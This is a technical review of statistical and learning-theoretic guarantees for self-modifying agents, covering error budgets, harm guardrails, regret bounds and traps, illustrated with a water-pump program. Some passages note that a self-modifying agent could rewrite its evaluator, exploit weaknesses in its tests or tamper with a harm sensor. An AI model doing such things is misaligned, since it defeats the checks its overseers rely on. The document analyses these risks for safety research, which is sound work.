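These numbers are small compared with the 300 billion trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 billion, because the test measures only an average. If a new version of the pump program improves the average score by 0.1 but wrecks the network once in a million runs, the wrecks lower its average by at most a few millionths, so the new version will probably pass. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

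It also requires the program to finalize each candidate before drawing the test data and to make no modifications that affect the evaluator. A program that may rewrite all of its code could rewrite the evaluator too, so the designers would have to put the evaluator out of its reach. Wu and colleagues note that an error budget cannot repair a badly chosen objective or contaminated data.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of a program that adjusts its method for computing integrals. When the program adopted every change that passed screening, 76.5% of the histories included at least one false improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Confirming each change separately, with no overall budget, also produced no false improvements and took slightly fewer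 evaluations than using the error budget.

In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of histories with an error from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, and the program ended with lower utility in all four settings. By the tenth confirmation test, a real gain of 0.10 had only a 4.6% chance of passing, and no test limited to 512 observations could have given it more than a 14.6% chance.

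Wu and colleagues also ran the gate for two rounds on a real image classifier. It accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected a second that made almost no difference. They now treat the learning experiments in the 2025 version as exploratory. That version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on a standard image benchmark, but a matched comparison gives a gain of 1.5 points.

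They also prove that a system of this type eventually stops accepting changes if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence in each test can be. The proof does not give a useful estimate of when this happens.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider it too conservative to budget for any error at all. They instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. Each acceptance lets later tests be less strict, so the budget does not run out in the same way. They tested the method on language-model agents that modify the software around the model. When the agents accepted every change with a higher score, 45.59% of accepted changes made performance worse, compared with 2.78% under the new method.

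About one accepted change in 36 was therefore still harmful. That may be tolerable if a later change can repair the damage, but Wu and colleagues chose to limit the chance of any error because one harmful change can do permanent damage. Their choice is safer for a pump program that could wreck its network, provided the average score reflects the damage.

A self-modifying agent may also learn to propose changes that exploit weaknesses in the tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar budget to a language model that edits its own settings. It also tries to correct for the way each edit changes the conditions of the test. The statistical components have published guarantees, but the safety of the combination is unproved.

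### Limits computed at run time

An agent can also compute a guarantee as it goes along. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms that output an upper limit, before each episode, on how far their current policy falls short of the best one. A human can then step in if the limit is too high. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using these certificates to decide when to deploy a policy.

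If a fatal action reduces value by v, the chance of one in the coming episode is at most U/v, plus a small probability that the certificate is wrong. This limit does not weaken with time, because each certificate starts from the present. But the method requires a task divided into episodes, its efficient versions are for environments with few enough states to list in a table, and each certificate covers a policy for a whole episode rather than a single action.

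In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm. They consider several theories of the world, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. Most of the theories may be wrong about whether the action is harmful, but the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is never lower than the true probability.

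The method keeps only plausible theories, so that an absurd one can't block an action. It ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. While it is there, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper limit on the true probability, for every action the agent considers.

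The proof uses a martingale argument of the sort Steinhardt had in mind. On average, evidence does not increase the inverse of the true theory's probability, so the chance that the probability itself ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The argument avoids Yudkowsky's objection about shifts of context because it does not need independent samples. It still assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory has a prior probability above zero.

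In the earlier example, the pump program gave cracked pipes a probability of 5% and accepted the rewrite. Suppose low pressure contaminates the water with probability 0.9 if the pipes are cracked, and never if they are sound. Averaged over both theories, the risk is 0.045. If δ is 0.1, α has to be below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the cracked-pipe theory easily stays in the set. The method therefore puts the risk at 0.9 and blocks the rewrite until evidence pushes the probability of cracked pipes below about 0.5%.

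Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler limit that does not require selecting theories. It is the largest product of a theory's probability and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here that is 0.045/0.005 = 9, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the theory with the largest product eventually gives a valid limit by itself, but the theorem includes no bound on how much data this takes.

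These limits apply to harm as a separate event, so the designers do not have to assign it a negative value in the utility function. They do need a source of information about what counts as harm. Suppose the pump program learns about contamination from a sensor. As long as the sensor works, the theories "the water is contaminated" and "the sensor reports contamination" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both will probably stay in the set. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the method can block the first attempt to tamper.

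Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward is too high, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent received little reward. The guardrail blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of harm was 0.5.

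Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm, since 25 actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Risk therefore still accumulates under a fixed limit on each action. The designers could also apply the budget schedule here and allow the i-th action a harm probability of at most c/(i(i + 1)), which would keep the total risk below c + δ. With c = 0.01, however, the threshold for the thousandth action is about one in 100 million. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep such a guardrail from greatly overestimating harm, and at that threshold even a slight overestimate could block every action the pump program might take.

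## How long before the guarantee says anything

The limits on fatal actions above assume a regret of 0.01 or 0.001. A learning agent reaches regret that low only after enough experience, and a proof that regret vanishes in the limit does not show how much it needs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T over T steps, so a regret bound above T holds for every algorithm, including one that always picks the worst action. If the bound first drops below T after thousands of years, it gives a city no reason to trust its pump program today.

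### The bound for UCRL2

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a standard bound for Markov decision processes, which are environments with a fixed set of states where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent sees its state but does not know these probabilities. The diameter D is the average number of steps the best route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this is longest. A finite diameter rules out traps, because the agent can always get back.

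The UCRL2 algorithm extends the confidence rule for levers to such environments. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state and uses the results to work out which rewards and transition probabilities are plausible. It then picks the plausible environment where an agent could earn the most reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for that environment. It recalculates once its count for any action in any state has doubled.

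Jaksch and colleagues measure regret without discounting, against the best long-run average reward. With S states, A actions and a probability of at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ)).

Divided by T, this tends to zero. Suppose that the pump program faces 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, and that δ is 0.05. Then 34 × D × S is 6,800, and the bound is below T only if

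T > 6,800² × 4 × ln(20T).

This first happens at about 4.7 billion steps.

| Average loss per step that the bound guarantees | Steps needed | Time at one decision a minute |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 4.7 billion | 8,900 years |
| 0.1 | 556 billion | 1.1 million years |
| 0.01 | 64 trillion | 122 million years |

The 5% chance that the bound fails, δ, has little effect on the number of steps required. Because δ appears only inside the logarithm, reducing it to one in a billion would raise the first figure to just 8.1 billion steps.

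A better growth rate doesn't necessarily help either. Jaksch and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with ln T, if the best policy earns g more per step than the second best. Its main term is 34² × D²S²A × ln(T)/g. If g is 0.1, this term alone exceeds T until about 45 billion steps.

### Loose constants and real limits

UCRL2 may do much better than its bound. To find out how much of the delay is unavoidable, one needs a lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can achieve. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, some environment of the given size causes an expected regret of at least

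0.015 × √(D × S × A × T).

The theorem requires at least 10 states and 10 actions, a diameter of at least 20 × log_A S, and at least DSA steps. The pump example has too few actions, so this calculation uses 20 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 30. At 13,500 steps, every algorithm loses at least 0.01 per step on average in some environment of this size. UCRL2's bound guarantees a loss that low only after 1.6 quadrillion steps. The number of steps needed to guarantee that loss lies between these two figures.

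UCRL2's bound for this larger example drops below T at about 119 billion steps, where it is roughly 300,000 times the lower bound. Most of that gap comes from the constants 34 and 0.015, which account for a factor of about 2,270. Theorists often leave such constants out when they state a bound. The different dependence on D and S accounts for a factor of about 24, and the logarithm for about 5. The comparison is rough because the upper bound holds with 95% probability and the lower bound concerns an average.

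Later work has closed the gap in D and S. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) reaches the same rate with a constant of 491, but its proof applies only once T exceeds an eighth power of an expression in D, S and A. For the pump program's 20 states, this requires more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Even if the bound held from the start, it would exceed T for more than 7 billion steps, longer than UCRL2's bound does.

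A more practical improvement is to make the algorithm less cautious. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a successor to UCRL2 that has tighter confidence ranges and an initial learning phase about ten times shorter.

### A password that takes a trillion guesses

Some delays are not the fault of the analysis. One might hope that simple environments are quick to learn, where simplicity means a short description. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the hope is for a regret bound of the form

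Kᵃ × Dᵇ × Tᶜ, with c below 1.

In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy shows with a guessing game that no such bound exists, even without traps.

Suppose a terminal has two keys, 0 and 1, and a 40-digit password. After the agent types 40 digits, the terminal either opens or clears the entry. While it is open, the agent can press 0 to keep it open or 1 to start again. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the terminal is open and nothing otherwise. The environment has a short description, just these rules and the 40 digits, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in under 80 steps. But a wrong entry rules out only that password. An agent that tries the possibilities one by one needs about 2³⁹ attempts on average, or 22 trillion key presses. Each additional digit roughly doubles the time.

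The hoped-for bound fails, for example, when a = b = 1, c = 1/2 and T is 2³⁹, about 550 billion steps. The bound is then 40 × 80 × √T, or about 2.4 billion, but the agent can test only about 1% of the passwords in that time, so its expected regret is close to 550 billion. With larger exponents a and b, the bound still fails for long enough passwords, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every power of n.

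UCRL2's bound is consistent with this example because it depends on the number of states, and the terminal has about a trillion, one for nearly every partial entry. A machine with only 80 states could also run the terminal, since it only has to store how many digits the agent has typed and whether all of them were right. But if the agent cannot see these states, it faces the same search.

Kosoy notes that password games arise in this way in regular decision processes, where a small machine of this kind determines how the past affects the future. Ronca and De Giacomo avoid them by assuming that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. That assumption excludes the terminal, which random typing opens about once in a trillion entries. Kosoy considers it an interesting starting point, but clearly not general enough.

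*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a related limit. An agent can settle for a reward of 1/2 per step, or give that up to try an action that has a small probability ε of leading to a state with a reward of 1. The diameter is 1/ε, so here it does reflect the difficulty. But if ε might be zero, the agent can never be sure that further attempts are pointless. An efficient learner that doesn't know ε in advance therefore can't achieve logarithmic regret when ε is zero.

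### Policies tuned to a known horizon

UCRL2 takes δ as an input but not T, so it has an anytime guarantee. In many other theorems, the designers can tune the policy to a horizon they know in advance. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) contains a recent example. In a robust bandit, a hypothesis specifies only a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary chooses from that set in every round. Regret compares the agent's reward with the most it could guarantee against any adversary if it knew the true hypothesis.

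Kosoy and Pathak's simplest algorithm plays the same arm for a block of n rounds and averages the results to reduce noise. Its regret over T rounds is at most n + T/√n, leaving out constants and logarithms, so the designers set n to about T^(2/3). For a million rounds they would use blocks of 10,000, which limits the average loss per round to about 0.02. If the agent keeps the same blocks for a billion rounds, the limit drops to about 0.01 and can't go lower, however long the agent runs. With blocks of a million, it would be 0.002.

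Tuning matters much more when there are traps. In an online discussion of one of Kosoy's early results on delegation, a reader objected to her claim of low regret. The reader argued that the agent relies on a sometimes mistaken advisor to avoid traps, so it has some positive probability of falling into one and losing reward at every later step. Its expected regret should therefore grow in proportion to time.

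Kosoy answered that this is true of a fixed policy. If it has probability p of falling into a trap early on, its regret after t steps is at least of order p × t. But her theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon, and an advisor who also becomes more careful as the horizon grows. If the probability p(t) tends to zero, p(t) × t grows more slowly than t. The table illustrates this with a trap that removes all of the agent's reward from the first step.

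| Horizon in steps | Expected loss, fixed policy with p = 1% | Expected loss, tuned policies with p = t^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 1 million |

Each figure in the last column is for a different policy. A policy tuned for a million steps has a 1% chance of ruin, and if it then runs for a billion steps, its expected loss is at least 10 million. In environments without traps, an agent can avoid this problem by restarting each time its horizon ends, with a new horizon twice as long. But restarting does not get it out of a trap, so the risk it took in the first period remains.

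Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the goal. If the designers value the future at a fixed discount rate, they know the effective horizon before the program starts and can tune the policy to it. But if a city wants clean water for as long as possible, there is no fixed horizon to tune the policy to.

### Learning from structure instead of repetition

Kosoy hopes to address slow bounds mainly by using structure in the world, and in 2018 she proposed studying three kinds of hierarchy. The first separates processes by speed. In a water network, pressure changes within seconds while pipes corrode over decades, so an agent planning for corrosion can treat the fast changes as a steady background. The second separates processes by spatial scale, and she suggested studying it with methods physicists use to relate small-scale and large-scale behaviour. The third is a hierarchy of hypotheses,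 in which the agent first learns what general kind of environment it is in and then narrows this down.

Bounds based on such hierarchies might not require the agent to run many times as long as the environment takes to reset or settle into its long-run behaviour. For example, a pump program with a good model of corrosion should not have to run until the pipes have been replaced several times before its bound becomes informative.

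Learning about the parts of a system separately can make the bound informative far sooner. Thirty valves that can each be open or shut have 2³⁰ joint states, over a billion. With only 4 actions and a diameter of 10, UCRL2's bound for that many states stays above the trivial limit for more than 10²⁵ steps. If the valves do not affect each other and the program can learn about each one separately, the same formula for two states falls below the limit after about 40 million steps.

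Theorems already exist for hierarchies that the designers supply. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) studies agents that are given options, which are routines lasting several steps, such as "fill the tank". It proves upper and lower bounds on these agents' regret and gives conditions under which an agent with options does better than one that has to choose every step.

Kosoy's own proposals are at an earlier stage. The 2023 overview describes a formal language that builds environments out of independent parts and layers of fast and slow processes. An algorithm can find the best policy for such an environment in time polynomial in the length of its description, but the overview lists regret bounds for learning these environments as future work. It also proposes splitting the world into a background that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, and a foreground that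 it can. A bound might then depend only on the diameter of the foreground, since an agent cannot trap itself by affecting the weather. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy names learning from such structure as a main focus and hopes for exponential savings in data and computing time. The proposal does not report a theorem that achieves these aims.

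### Regret that counts only what can be learned

Hierarchies do not help with a random password, because it has no structure to exploit. For this case Kosoy proposes changing what regret measures. Bayesian regret compares the agent with a policy that knows which hypothesis is true. If each password is a separate hypothesis, that policy types the right digits immediately, and the agent's regret is very large. The designers could instead use a single hypothesis which says only that there is a terminal with a randomly chosen password. The best policy for this hypothesis also has to guess, so an agent that guesses equally well has no regret, although it earns the same reward as before.

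Kosoy wants a principled way to decide which information belongs in the hypothesis and which counts as chance, and she suggests using sophistication. The sophistication of some data is the length of the shortest program that, together with its input, forms a nearly shortest description of the data. It measures how much structure the data contain. A record of a thousand coin tosses takes about a thousand bits to describe, but almost all of them are input to a program that prints whatever it receives, so the record's sophistication is close to zero.

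With P for the structured information in the environment's description and R for the random remainder, Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of the form

Pᵃ × 2^(ηR) × Dᵇ × Tᶜ,

where a, b, c and η are constants and c is below 1. An agent would then pay an exponential price only for random information, and could learn even a complicated environment quickly if its complexity consisted of structure. Kosoy presents the formula as something to hope for, and a proof does not seem to have appeared since.

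Such a bound would be strong evidence that a successor learns well, but the successor could still earn no reward for a very long time. A version that treats random facts purely as chance would have another safety drawback. If the location of a cracked pipe counts as chance, a pump program could flood a street before finding the crack and still have no regret, because the policy it is compared with did not know the location either.

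### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The newest theorems in Kosoy's programme mainly relax the assumption of realizability. Appel and Kosoy prove upper and lower bounds that do not match but are close enough to determine which problems an agent can learn with regret below T^α for some α < 1. They do not consider how much computation the agent needs.

For one class of robust bandits, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can have a better rate. They also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so those versions probably have no efficient algorithm.

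Kosoy and Pathak also explain why sublinear regret is too weak a standard for an efficient learner. Suppose an algorithm needs about 2⁴⁰ operations for some calculation. It can put the calculation off until it has taken about 2⁴⁰ steps, when the work is small compared with the amount of data. The delayed algorithm runs in polynomial time and still has sublinear regret, even though it learned nothing useful for about a trillion steps. They therefore require regret of at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero. This requirement rules out this kind of delay, but the polynomial can still be large, so the bound is not guaranteed to be useful within a realistic time.

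### Waiting for a proof

An agent that acts only on proofs has no learning period, so if its axioms are true, its first action is as reliable as its billionth. But the axioms must already contain much of what a learning agent would find out. If they leave open how often levers A and B pay out, the agent can never prove that A is better. A record of past presses does not help, because any finite record is logically possible for any odds strictly between 0 and 1. The confidence rule needs no such proof. If the levers' payout rates differ by 0.4, its bound limits the average loss to about 0.1 after a thousand presses.

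Even if a proof exists, the agent may not find it in any reasonable time, as the factor of 10²⁰ in Schmidhuber's proof search illustrates. The agent also has no general way to work out when to give up searching, for the same reason that logical induction has no general deadlines.

Proofs do not shorten the search for a password either. If the axioms do not determine the password, the agent can prove that trying every possibility will open the terminal within 44 trillion key presses, but it cannot prove that any particular entry will work.

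The proof-based pump program leaves its code unchanged until it finds a proof, and in the meantime it takes only actions that it has already proved acceptable. UCRL2 acts from the first step, and for the first 4.7 billion steps its theorem does not rule out losing all the reward it could have earned.

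## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of learnability

UCRL2's bound takes billions of steps to become informative, but it eventually does, because a finite diameter lets the agent recover from any mistake. If an environment may contain traps, more steps might not help at all. For some pairs of environments, no learning algorithm can do well in both, however much time or computing power it has.

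### Two environments that no policy can learn

Kosoy shows this with a small example of two environments. In the first, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it stays there as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves permanently to a state that gives no reward. The second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

Let p be the probability that a policy takes a at its first step. The agent has not yet seen anything that depends on the environment, so p is the same in both. The best policy earns a utility of 1. A wrong first step leaves only the initial reward, which is worth 1 − γ, so it costs γ. The policy's regret is therefore at least (1 − p)γ where a is safe and at least pγ where b is safe. These two numbers add up to γ, so one of them must be at least half of it:

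larger of the two regrets ≥ γ/2.

At γ = 0.99, this regret is 0.495. As γ approaches 1, it approaches one half, so the pair is not learnable, because learnability requires the regret to approach zero. The regret can be even larger with more actions. If only one of ten actions is safe, and the class has an environment for each possibility, every policy has a regret of at least 0.9γ in one of those environments.

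The same problem arises in any class that contains both environments, including the class of all computable environments that AIXI considers. An agent that acts only on proofs can avoid the gamble if doing nothing is safe. Kosoy removes this option in another version of the example, where one of two buttons leads to heaven, the other leads to hell, and an agent that presses neither within a minute goes to hell.

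An irreversible loss is a trap only if a better policy would have avoided it. Kosoy gives the heat death of the universe as a possible example of an irreversible state that is not a trap, because no agent can avoid it. For the same reason, the second law of thermodynamics does not by itself make an environment unlearnable.

### A successor that the agent cannot test first

Suppose the pump program's present code yields a utility of 0.5, and someone offers it a draft of new code. A good draft would yield 1 and a bad one 0. The switch is permanent, and nothing the program can observe beforehand depends on whether the draft is good.

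Suppose the program adopts the draft with probability q. Its regret is 0.5 × (1 − q) if the draft is good, because it may miss the improvement, and 0.5 × q if the draft is bad. The two add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

| Policy | Regret if the draft is good | Regret if the draft is bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the old code | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always adopt the draft | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
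| Toss a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Waiting doesn't help because no information arrives. A later switch affects only the utility still to come, so q becomes a discounted average and the same argument applies.

The coin toss has the lowest worst-case regret, but few cities would want it, because a bad draft would have a 50% chance of ruining the water supply. A missed improvement of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5 count equally towards regret. If a good draft would gain g and a bad one would lose l, the lowest possible worst-case regret is gl/(g + l). If the present code already yields 0.9, g is 0.1 and l is 0.9, so this is only 0.09, and a program that always refuses has a regret of at most 0.1. The impossibility therefore matters most when a successor could be much better than the present agent.

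Tests help to the extent that good and bad drafts behave differently in them. Let d be the largest difference, over all sets of test results, between the probability that a good draft produces a result in the set and the probability that a bad draft does. The worst-case regret is then at least 0.25 × (1 − d). If a good draft always passes and a bad one passes 80% of the time, d is 0.2 and the worst-case regret is still at least 0.2. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would require a d of at least 0.96. If a simulator leaves out the cracked pipe, d is zero for any fault that only the crack would reveal.

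In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy suggested treating any event that destroys the agent or alters its code as a move into a state with no exit. The reward of that state is the expected utility of the world continuing without the original agent. The utilities of 1 and 0 for the two drafts are rewards of this kind. She also noted that it is unclear how an agent could learn to anticipate such states, because once it observes one, it can no longer use what it has learned.

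According to Kosoy, most known regret bounds either assume that the environment has no traps or divide time into episodes, so that earlier disasters no longer count. The standard bounds therefore exclude irreversible self-modification. Designers could make some rewrites reversible by having a separate machine restore the old code after a fault. But the standard theorems would then apply only if the new code could not disable that machine and no fault did lasting damage before the machine acted.

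Kosoy considers the usual assumptions unacceptable for a spaceship or surgery, where one mistake can be fatal and a simulation may not capture everything that matters. She concludes that overcoming the problem requires prior knowledge of the environment.

### A guarantee that forgives past mistakes

One could instead weaken the guarantee until some agent can meet it in every computable environment. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined such a standard, strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, the difference between the best achievable value and the agent's value tends to zero with probability 1. Both values are measured from the agent's present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap meets the standard automatically.

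Unlike low regret, this standard is achievable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets it in all computable environments as long as Inq's horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when the expected information gain from exploring is higher.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. They assume that the true environment never offers a value approaching the maximum, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent in the real world that cannot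 destroy itself has lost much of its normal capacity. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, as mental hospitals know.

The proof first shows that the agent tries every computable plan. Suppose the pump program carries out one such plan, shutting every valve for ten minutes at midnight, only five times in its whole life. An imaginary environment could behave exactly like the real one until the plan's sixth run and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the program's experience in it is the same as in the real one, because the sixth run never happens. Completing the plan once more would bring the maximum reward there, but the program's actual value stays below that maximum and the gap never closes, so the program is not asymptotically optimal in the imaginary environment. An agent that meets the standard must therefore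 carry out the plan infinitely often, provided that the occasion for it keeps recurring.

Small risks of destruction add up over a long series of self-modifications. If an agent faces at least a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed in each run, its chance of surviving 10,000 separate runs is at most about 0.005%, and this chance tends to zero as the runs continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time. The result covers an agent that uses posterior sampling, the method behind several of Kosoy's bounds. They add that all known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption is false.

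The theorem does not apply to an agent that has low regret from its starting point in a narrower class of environments, because its regret would include the full loss from its own destruction. Kosoy made a related distinction in 2018 between her limits, in which the discount factor approaches 1, and limits in time, which let an agent give up most of its utility early on. But no agent can have low regret from the start across all computable environments, and the weaker guarantee that agents can achieve there leads them to ruin. Cohen and colleagues note that an algorithm that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse, while one that wrongly makes the usual assumption that every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

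### Relying on a good prior

In the comments on Kosoy's 2018 agenda, one reader proposed giving up optimality across a broad class of environments and instead having the agent maximize expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. The reader would not exclude either version of the two buttons, and thought it made sense to demand asymptotic optimality for limited optimization problems but not for steering a civilization. The reader thought an agent that uses what it already knows would have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes, but did not expect this of any useful agent that attains asymptotic optimality.

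Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent deciding that it has explored enough. In the bird's version, lever A always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever B either never gives a reward, or gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 at every press from then on. The bird assigns a probability of 1/2 to lever B never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving rewards from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

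Trying B at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always pressing A. The best policy for this prior therefore explores early on. But suppose the bird presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B never gives a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. From then on the bird presses only A. If B starts giving rewards at step 200, the bird misses half the available reward for the rest of its life.

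If B might be deadly, the same caution would keep the bird alive. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring in this way. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be giving up something valuable.

Kosoy replied that an agent with a simple prior can do very badly in the actual world, as in her example of the agent that never lifts its left arm. The pump program could make the same mistake with the new draft. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the draft being bad, it keeps the old code. If the draft is actually good, the program permanently loses 0.5 and never learns this. Kosoy thinks that some optimism is part of rationality and has worked well in the past. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not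 know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. As far as she knew, nobody seriously worried about a physics experiment until the twentieth century, when physicists knew enough to name specific dangers.

That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one of those experiments had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to count it. The reader conceded that specifying the right prior directly seems hard, and that learning theory might help with choosing one.

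### Why planning with traps is hard

An agent also has to compute which policy is best under its prior. In 2018 Kosoy suspected, without proof, that this is feasible for some learnable classes but not in general. Her 2023 overview states that when environments may contain traps, even approximating this Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard. This is true even when there are only a few hypotheses, all deterministic and with few states.

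Suppose that the pump program must set 100 switches in a fixed order and can never go back to an earlier one. It has several hundred equally probable theories of the network, each of which names three switch settings. If a theory is true, the network becomes permanently safe as soon as the program chooses any of that theory's three settings, and fails permanently if the program passes the last switch without choosing one.

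Until the network becomes safe, the program learns only that it is not safe yet, so its plan amounts to a fixed list of 100 settings. If the discount factor is so close to 1 that timing doesn't matter, the best plan is the list that satisfies the most theories. There are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, about 10³⁰, and finding the best one is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to satisfy any fixed share of the theories above 7/8, even when some list satisfies them all. If the program could go through the switches twice, it could easily solve the problem by turning every switch on the first time and off the second.

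The result concerns the hardest cases, whereas choosing between keeping the old code and adopting a single draft takes only one comparison. But the result means that a good prior is not enough for an agent with limited computing power, since the agent may be unable to find the policy the prior favours. Kosoy leaves open how close an efficient algorithm can come to that policy in general. She hopes metacognitive agents can help, because running most programs on their internal computer does no lasting harm.

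### Worlds that are safe to explore

The remaining option is to keep the guarantee and shrink the class of environments. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. This would include deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for it. Such a prior cannot give positive probability to both versions of the two-action example, because average regret would then never fall below wγ, where w is the probability of the less likely version. The claim therefore implies that a natural prior excludes such pairs, and an agent that relies on that prior is safe only if the true environment is one the prior includes.

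Kosoy suggested in 2018 that humanity may have avoided traps mainly because it lives in a relatively favourable environment and in some sense knows this. A single person or small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She made a similar argument about evolution, since no gene sequence has destroyed all life on Earth in billions of years. She remarked that the hypothesis is not encouraging about the risks from AI, but later called that remark very speculative.

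The reader who preferred a good prior objected that people avoid some traps by thinking. To deal with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments needed scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover in one lifetime. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and governments can't test theories of deterrence by starting wars. The survival of life as a whole is also a low standard, since most species have died out. The reader would not be satisfied if 99% of humans died.

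Kosoy replied that each generation can use what earlier ones learned, so the need for accumulated knowledge does not count against her hypothesis. As far as she knew, governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, so the case is little evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. She also did not equate learning with blind trial and error, since an agent that already knows nuclear war is a bad idea does not need to try it.

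The reader then asked about an agent that is less sure. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would set back other destructive technologies. If the agent uses posterior sampling, it has a 5% chance of acting on this hypothesis in each learning period. If its beliefs do not change, it is more likely than not to have started a war within 14 periods.

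Kosoy's answer was that the agent should penalize hypotheses under which its own initial policy does badly. She sketched a prior that does this:

new weight of μ ∝ original weight of μ × exp(−β × regret in μ).

Here β sets the degree of optimism, and the regret is that of an agent already using the new weights. The reader called this a hack. It assumes, with no explanation, that the world is favorable to the agent.

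The two-button example confirms this. If each version has an original weight of one half, β is 10, and we ignore the small random errors that Kosoy's sketch also allows for, one solution to the equation is an agent that presses A and is 99.995% sure that A leads to heaven. Another is an agent that presses B and is just as sure that B does. In both cases the confidence comes from the formula, since the agent has no evidence about either button.

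The reader proposed starting from specific features of the world. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally, and most effects of an action fade out. Small systems often resemble large ones, so people can use one to model the other. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and thought that several of them amount to the claim that the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it.

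That condition gives little reassurance about successors. A better successor is meant to optimize more powerfully, and a small change in a computer can have very large effects. The reader noted that where such effects are predictable, someone has often built the system and understands it. That may be true of the pump program's current code, but it is less likely for code that a much smarter successor writes.

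### Exploring layer by layer

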